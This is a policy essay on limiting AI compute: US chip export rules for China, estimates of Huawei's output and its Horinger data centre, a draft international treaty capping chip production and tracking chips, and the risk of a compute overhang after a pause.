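Twelve million TPP is the capacity of 758 H100s or 222 B300s, enough to perform almost 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Because the limit applies to total capacity, faster chips don't weaken it, though software progress does. It also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it by splitting one system between two buildings.

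The table shows how the permitted level changed and how far behind the permitted chips were. The last row uses Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, whose TPP is about 140,000 if it performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second.

| In force from | Permitted level | Best Nvidia data-centre chip open to China | TPP compared with Nvidia's newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limit | H800, from 2023 | Same as the H100 |
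| November 2023 | Lowered | H20 | 15% of the H100 |
| April 2025 | Lowered | H20, with a licence | 7% of the B200 |
| January 2026 | Raised | H200, with a licence | 29% of the B300 |
| November 2026 | Unchanged for chips, new limit on renting | H200, with a licence | 11% of Rubin |

The H200 went from 29% to 11% of the newest chip within a year, although nobody lowered the limit on chips.

### China's share of computing capacity

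Bogaart and colleagues put China's share of AI compute at 10% and the United States' at 72%, counting only chips inside each country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI reported a SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total had reached China.

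Chinese companies also make their own AI chips, and Huawei makes the most. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300. In 8-bit operations, it is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 production is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

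The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, gives an even lower estimate. It expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 1 to 2% of American production. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, the top of that range is less than half of Epoch AI's figure. The percentages differ partly because American production includes companies other than Nvidia.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor in AI chips. Chinese companies stockpiled millions of foreign HBM stacks before the US restricted their sale, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that is easier to get, so they suit only the part of inference that needs a lot of arithmetic.

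Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would produce nearly 200 times as much computing capacity in 2026, because it has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte. By 2028 Chinese factories should have narrowed the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's faster chips will get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much.

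The processors are the other bottleneck. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of them. Export limits keep the most advanced printing machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage until 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking two layers of transistors, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, about two years after Nvidia's.

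### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Production estimates depend on many assumptions, so evidence from an actual site is useful. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, a campus in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units on each building, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and how much power the computers inside could draw.

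The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that its buildings probably contain no powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough dense cooling equipment for 286 megawatts of computers. Colour smears on the images showed that cooling fans were turning at some buildings, and water vapour appeared above another cooling tower. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

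They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside, allowing four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate would be too high if Huawei had left many racks empty, and satellite images can't show whether it did.

Cottier and Bye estimate this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI now estimates, the share is closer to 5%. The fourth building, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) expects to be running by late December, would raise the share back to 7%.

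Horinger's computers also draw more power, about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent even without cooling, which is 50% more than an H100 with all its supporting equipment. China has plenty of electricity, so power is probably a smaller obstacle than the supply of chips.

Horinger is about two years behind the world's largest site. Epoch AI lists a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents as the largest in August 2024, almost exactly Horinger's size in August 2026. Horinger should grow to 141,000 by February 2028, but the largest site passed that level between September 2024 and February 2025, so Horinger would then be at least three years behind. It would have 4% of the capacity that Meta expects at Hyperion by January 2028. China as a whole may not fall behind as quickly, because two other Chinese sites may already be slightly larger than Horinger and Huawei could start more buildings.

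### Whether the limits are temporary

A Huawei executive said in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The best evidence for this view is the growth of Chinese manufacturing. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If Huawei used all of this capacity, SMIC could make tens of millions of AI processors a year. But those processors would need memory, and Huawei competes with other Chinese chip designers for it.

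Huawei also connects more chips to make up for their lower speed. Nvidia's fastest links join 72 chips, while Huawei's current system joins 384 and its next one will join up to 8,192. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* calculates that 16,000 Ascend 910Cs have the arithmetic speed of 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips, so Huawei needs about three times as many chips to match Blackwell, which is expensive but possible.

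In practice the larger systems probably do worse than this ratio suggests. Huawei can't give thousands of chips full-speed links to one another, so messages between distant chips pass through shared and sometimes congested parts of the network. Its software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. The disadvantage is smaller in inference, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that the best Ascend 950 and the B300 offer about the same memory speed per dollar, although the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic.

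Others say that a fixed limit becomes stricter in relative terms as the newest chips improve. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures also suggest that Huawei would remain far behind, but they don't support the hundredfold claim. A hundredfold increase on Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 88 million, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. But even if China's memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year.

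So far the gap between individual Huawei and Nvidia chips has widened. Epoch AI found that Huawei's 910B was about a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 when both came out in 2022. The Ascend 950 is a fifth to a seventh as fast as the B300, depending on the number format, and the gap in 4-bit speed should grow to about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moves to Rubin. China's share of total capacity is harder to follow over time, because the available estimates count chips in different ways. Huawei's output is forecast to fall from almost 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028, but this depends on when its foreign memory runs out and could prove wrong if Huawei finds other supplies.

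These figures do not show how much of the gap the export limits caused. American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese companies anyway. The limits on memory and chip-making machines matter at least as much as the limit on finished chips, because without those limits Huawei could replace the chips Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

Licences could also narrow the gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. That many sales would be difficult under the January rule, however, because Nvidia would first have to ship six million H200s to American customers, more than the 4.5 million chips of all kinds it sold in 2025.

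America's lead over China is much smaller in AI models than in hardware. *America and China*, an article in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, puts the lead in models at six to nine months, although the United States has about seven times as much compute. If American capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a sevenfold lead equals about two years of growth. Chinese developers seem to make up much of the difference by using published methods, training on the output of stronger models, and renting computers. The November rule may reduce renting, but it is too recent to have produced results.

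### What export limits leave unsettled for a worldwide limit

The American rules are meant to keep China behind the United States in computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that the January conditions should prevent China's computing capabilities from exceeding American ones, and the bureau's volume limit rises with American purchases. A worldwide limit on AI would instead have to keep everyone below a fixed amount of computing.

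By that test, China already has a lot of hardware. At 40% utilisation, Horinger's chips would perform about 10^27 FLOP in a year, the level at which Aguirre would ban training. They would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than four days. Even if Huawei's software halved the utilisation, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that.

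A worldwide limit would also lose an advantage of limiting only some countries, which fall further behind as chips sold elsewhere improve. The H200 became weaker by comparison in 2026 because Nvidia kept improving its products for everyone else. If no country could buy faster chips, a country at the limit would stay level with the leaders, and its own software progress would still make its hardware more useful. Chip companies would also have more reason to resist, since they would lose sales in every country and not only in China.

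Parrack (2026), however, sees the American lead as a reason to slow down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* puts the lead in compute at nine to one and argues that the United States could delay its most advanced AI without losing its position. It also considers the objections that export limits might fail during the delay, or that China might pool its computers while American companies kept theirs separate.

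Parrack's argument is about what the United States could accept, but a worldwide limit would also need China's consent. A freeze at present levels would preserve the United States' nine-to-one lead, so China would have little reason to agree. An equal limit for both countries would remove that lead and require the United States to shut down far more hardware than China. The export rules of the past four years have not tested either arrangement, because the United States could impose them without China's agreement.

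## Limiting the production of chips, and what happens when a limit ends

Export limits determine who may buy AI chips, but they leave the industry free to make as many as it can sell. All the growth in computing capacity comes from that industry, and only a few companies in the world can carry out some of the production steps. Governments that wanted to slow the growth could therefore try to limit production.

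### The supply chain for AI chips

A chip factory prints the finest features of an AI processor with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and a packaging plant then joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes how few companies did most of this work in 2025:

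| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, for most AI chips |
| Making EUV machines | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 90% |
| Making HBM | Two or three companies |

TSMC made most AI processors with versions of a single process, which probably only two or three of its plants could run. It also packages many of the finished chips. China is building a separate supply chain, but its output is still small.

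With so few suppliers, governments could count chips at the source. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes making the leading chip companies hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the totals with the chips that owners had declared, and also check them against satellite images and electricity data. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect and could split a training run between them.

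The inspectors would have to distinguish AI chips from the smartphone processors that the same factories make. The treaty's drafters consider this easy at present, because AI chips have large amounts of HBM and special circuits for multiplying matrices. They cite the INF missile treaty of 1987 as a precedent for monitoring factories. It allowed inspections of former missile plants for thirteen years.

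Taiwan's status is a harder problem because TSMC makes most of the processors there, and China, which would lead the treaty with the United States, claims Taiwan as its territory. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain narrow by allowing exports of chip-making machines only to countries likely to accept inspections later. A way of making AI chips without huge factories would defeat this plan. He thinks this is unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

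### Factory costs and the fragility of progress

A leading chip factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $5 billion in 2010 and more than $9 billion in 2012, according to Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law*. TSMC's factory for its 2028 generation will cost more than $32 billion. As costs rose, the number of manufacturers able to produce each new generation of chips fell, from twenty at 130 nanometres to five at 20 to 22 nanometres.

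Gwern doubts that regulation would drive production into many small factories, because chip makers get better at making chips, and make them more cheaply, as they produce more. Even if it did, the small factories would make chips more expensive and slow their improvement, which is what the regulators wanted. A factory would also be hard to hide, since one plant can use 55 to 65 megawatts of power and large amounts of purified water.

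But rising costs have not made the industry financially weak. Gwern cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of chip-making equipment doubles every four years. If factory costs had followed it since 1998, a factory in 2028 would cost about $270 billion, more than eight times TSMC's figure. He also cites economic models in which companies would stop building more advanced factories between 2015 and 2025, but companies kept building them. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32 billion on Nvidia's GB300 alone, about the same as TSMC's figure for the 2028 factory.

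Accidents are better evidence that chip production is fragile. In December 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory factory dipped for less than a tenth of a second. The plant took two days to return to full operation, and the world's output of flash memory fell by 7.5% that quarter. In 2019, a 13-minute power cut at another Toshiba plant led to the loss of about 16% of a quarter's world output.

The floods in Thailand in October 2011 had longer-lasting effects. They struck a region with a quarter of the world's capacity for making hard drives. Drive prices had been halving every year, so Gwern, who bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 in March 2011, expected the price to be about $25 a year later. An equivalent drive cost $100 instead. The number of drives shipped recovered by September 2012, but the backup company Backblaze paid more per gigabyte than before the floods until September 2013.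 Prices never caught up with the old trend. Gwern had predicted 79 gigabytes per dollar for August 2014, but the actual figure was 33.

The floods may not explain all of this. Mergers left only three hard-drive makers, which reduced competition, and buyers were moving from desktop computers to tablets. Even so, the case is evidence against the idea that an industry stores up improvements during a disruption and releases them afterwards.

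None of these accidents held production down for decades. Doing that would take continuous enforcement, which Gwern thinks only states could manage. He compares it to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which only eight countries had sixty-seven years after Hiroshima, far fewer than people had expected. That record is encouraging for limiting advanced technology that takes rare skills, but chips have many more potential buyers than nuclear weapons because nearly every industry uses them.

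### Tracking new chips and finding old ones

Rapid growth helps governments that start tracking chips late. If sales grow by a factor g each year, the share of all capacity ever sold that reached buyers in the last n years is

share = 1 − 1 ÷ g^n

If total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it was delivered in the last year and 84% in the last two. If governments began recording every new chip today, the records would cover half of all capacity after nine months.

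A production limit would remove some of this advantage by stopping the growth. The last column below assumes that factories produce as much each year as they did in the year before tracking began. Neither column accounts for chips that owners retire.

| Years of tracking | Share tracked if sales grow 2.5× a year | Share tracked if production stays level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 38% |
| 2 | 84% | 55% |
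| 3 | 94% | 64% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% |

Tracking a high share of chips can still leave many untracked. The draft treaty would also require governments to find existing chips, because its drafters think the danger depends on the number of untracked chips rather than their share of the total.

The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If governments failed to find 1% of them, the missing 150,000 could perform about 2×10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, which is 2,000 times the level at which the treaty would ban training. That would be enough to train about twenty models at 10^26 FLOP each, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that. By July 2026, the world's total had more than doubled, so 1% of it was more than 300,000 H100-equivalents.

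The danger also depends on how the owners arrange the chips. The 150,000 missing H100s would need about 210 megawatts at a single site. The drafters think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. The missing chips would fill 150 sites of that size, and each site could perform about 1.2×10^25 FLOP in a year on its own, which is 12 times the treaty's limit. A state could plausibly hide this many chips, since by one estimate smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024.

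Untracked chips would eventually fail. The drafters put the life of an AI chip at only a few years, but this probably reflects when owners want a newer chip more than when the old one breaks. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, yet the price of renting one rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Owners usually replace a working chip once a newer one does much more with the same power and space. A production limit would leave fewer new chips to buy, so owners would keep the old ones longer. A government running a secret project would also care less about electricity costs.

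Even a high failure rate would solve the problem slowly. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed every year, 150,000 would fall to about 49,000 in five years. Better software would make up for the loss unless its progress slowed to less than 1.25 times a year. The low estimate of its current rate is 3 times a year.

### What the draft treaty would do to production

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and an international agency to enforce it. The MIRI draft of 2025 adds detailed rules for chips and the factories that make them.

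Under the proposed treaty, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries would have 120 days to move all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. The equipment rule is stricter because a country could otherwise build factories as a member, leave the treaty, and go on making chips for years.

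The United States and China could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. The draft gives no figure but says the cap should allow owners to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The size of the cap depends heavily on how long chips last. In mid-2026 the world had roughly 40 million H100-equivalents, of which buyers had received about 24 million in the previous year. If chips last five years, replacing them takes 8 million a year, so a cap at that level would cut production by two-thirds. Replacement takes about 13 million a year if chips last three years, and 4 million if they last ten.

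A cap on the number of chips would still let computing capacity grow if each new chip were faster than the one it replaced, so the treaty would also restrict research on better AI chips and better ways to make them.

The drafters considered destroying existing chips and closing the factories. This would lengthen the breakout time, the time a country would need to build a superintelligence after deciding to break the rules. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about three weeks. A country with no AI chips and no factories might need a decade or more to build what it needed. The drafters still prefer to leave chips in use under inspection, so that people can keep using existing AI models. If inspectors could not prevent smuggling, the alternative would be to ban all production of new AI chips.

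A limit that covered only the leading countries would be temporary. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without making others comply, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, factories and cloud computing could hold back the others.

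### Which losses of control are permanent

Waiting has a price if governments lose powers that they cannot get back. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each:

| Judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners defeat monitoring; AI companies gain too much influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
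| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train across small sites; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training becomes more efficient; new methods make large training runs less important; someone develops or releases a catastrophically dangerous model, or releases one that can operate without people |

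Barnett gives reasons for these ratings but no probabilities. His text is also less definite about hardware than the table is. Governments could recover chips from a few hidden sites if they cared enough, but he thinks that spreading chips among very many owners might be irreversible in practice. He would therefore discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing instead. New chips would also have to report their location in order to work.

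By these ratings, losing track of hardware is easier to reverse than software progress, since nobody can take back a published training method. But each makes the other worse, because a more efficient method is more useful to people with untracked chips. Barnett also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, so a long public negotiation could increase the number of hidden chips.

### The plans of 2026 to slow AI without making fewer chips

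Most plans from 2026 would leave factories alone and change how AI companies use their chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want each company to log all its computing work, sort it by purpose, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Companies would then move chips away from research that makes AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts this research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

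Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster, by a year. They consider a year too short to prevent disaster and would use it to prepare a more lasting arrangement, such as MIRI's treaty. They say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

Hardware growth would weaken this limit too, because the limit caps the share of the company's compute that goes to research, not the amount. Cutting that share from 64% to 15% would reduce research compute to less than a quarter of what it was. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, its research compute would return to its old level in about 19 months. If total compute grew as fast as OpenAI's did over the two years to December 2025, this would take a year.

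*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a slowdown in three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, does not want to halt training. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

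### How governments answered in September

Governments were unreceptive to even the milder plans. President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments replied that halting AI was not an option. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes the US Congress as divided and inactive. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its lead. China's state-owned *Global Times* reported his remarks alongside the views of Chinese experts, who saw both sides of the American debate as trying to hold China back (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

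Chinese suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an analyst who expected the two leaders to begin discussing AI safety at a meeting planned for 24 September, but thought any agreement was a long way off. Gwern, in an analysis based on the China of 2012, saw only a remote chance that China would join a limit on chip factories, citing its need for economic growth and its distrust of international agreements.

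Choussat and Khoja think a political shock could change these positions quickly. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors count warheads despite deep distrust. That precedent supports mutual inspection, but an agreement on chips would also have to settle how much computing each country could keep.

### The compute overhang

If governments ban larger training runs for five years but let factories keep selling chips, developers can use the accumulated chips as soon as the ban ends. Their next training run may then be many times larger than the last. Critics of a pause call this unused capacity a compute overhang. They fear that developers would soon make up the lost time, and that AI would improve in one sudden jump, without intermediate models to help people learn what to expect.

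The size of the jump depends mainly on chip production during the ban. The table gives the world's computing capacity at the end of a pause as a multiple of its capacity at the start. The third row does not account for retired chips.

| Production during the pause | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity keeps growing 2.5× a year | 6.3× | 98× |
| Growth slows to 1.5× a year | 2.3× | 7.6× |
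| Factories make as much each year as before the pause | 2.2× | 4× |
| Factories only replace old capacity | 1× | 1× |

Any software progress during the pause would add to these figures. But developers probably couldn't use all the new capacity immediately. They would have to learn to run clusters larger than any they had used before, and would face more breakdowns and lower utilisation. A large training run also takes months.

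OpenAI's experience suggests that stored-up capacity can cause a burst of progress. If gw is right, the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 came partly from compute that the company could not use well before. But this was a single company that was not under a ban, and other explanations are possible.

One reply to the overhang argument is that a pause would make chips a worse investment, so companies would buy fewer. Barnett notes that companies are building data centres because they expect AI to keep improving. If they stopped expecting that, growth might fall to the rate in the second or third row of the table.

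The direct effect of stopping training might be small, however. Five leading developers used about 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of its share for research and training. If the other four used the same proportion, research and training at all five took about 15% of the world's AI compute. Demand for running models was also strong enough in 2026 to push up the rent of four-year-old chips. The indirect effect could be much larger, because companies also buy chips to run the better models they expect to have later. Nobody has measured how much of today's spending depends on those future models. The plan from Larsen and Dean would keep more chips in use by paying customers, which would support investment and so tend to make the overhang larger.

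Limiting production as well is a more reliable answer. The draft treaty states that its production cap is meant to prevent rapid breakout, and a cap at replacement level would keep hardware from accumulating. The hard-drive industry's experience supports this answer, since prices did not return to their old trend after the flooded factories reopened. This evidence does not apply to a pause in which factories keep running, because no drives piled up in warehouses during the floods.

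A production cap could leave factories idle, and these could restart much sooner than a country could build new ones. To prevent a quick restart, governments would have to close some of them or convert them to make other chips. If governments later decided that AI was safe, expanding production again would take years.

Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they raised the permitted size of a training run threefold every year, a 98-fold increase would take a little over four years. Developers would still train the intermediate models, but only if the countries ended the limit by agreement. If the agreement collapsed, each country would have a strong reason to use its chips before its rivals did.

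The value of a pause that ends in a jump depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, since current models already show some of the behaviour that researchers need to correct. If the most important problems appear only in stronger models, researchers could not study them during a pause and would have less time to do so after a jump.

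### Costs to other users of computing

Most AI chips do not train leading models, and a production cap would affect their other uses too. Customers might gain at first from a ban on training. In 2025, OpenAI could have roughly doubled the compute available for running models by moving all its research and training compute to that use. After this initial gain, capacity for customers would stop growing while demand continued to rise.

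A limit on chip production would probably hurt small buyers most. Gwern's *Slowing Moore’s Law* describes a July 1993 explosion that destroyed a Japanese plant making 60% of the world's supply of a resin for packaging memory chips. Within weeks the price of memory on the open market rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte. Large computer makers with long-term contracts expected to pay about $30 more per machine, while small ones faced increases of $100 to $150. Cloud companies could outbid universities and start-ups for a fixed supply of AI chips, unless governments reserved some for the smaller buyers.

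Chip companies would also lose a great deal of money. Buyers spent $47.5 billion on Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, cutting sales of those two chips by two-thirds would cost the companies more than $120 billion a year if prices stayed the same, although scarcity would let them charge more for the chips they still sold.

The treaty's drafters acknowledge that their plan would impose costs on industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and forgo some benefits of better systems. It would also give governments monitoring powers that they could abuse. The drafters expect little effect on other electronics, because factories could keep making phone and computer chips. Limiting only AI chips might even make those products cheaper by freeing factory space and memory. Countries outside the treaty would fare worse, since members would need authorisation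 to sell them ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes.

Gwern's version would cost even more, because it would slow the improvement of processors in general. He concedes that it would probably keep the price of computing artificially high, hurting makers of cheap devices and people in poorer countries. Many businesses also plan on decades of further improvement. He writes that slower economic growth leads to deaths, and he does not claim to have shown that the benefits of delay would outweigh this harm.
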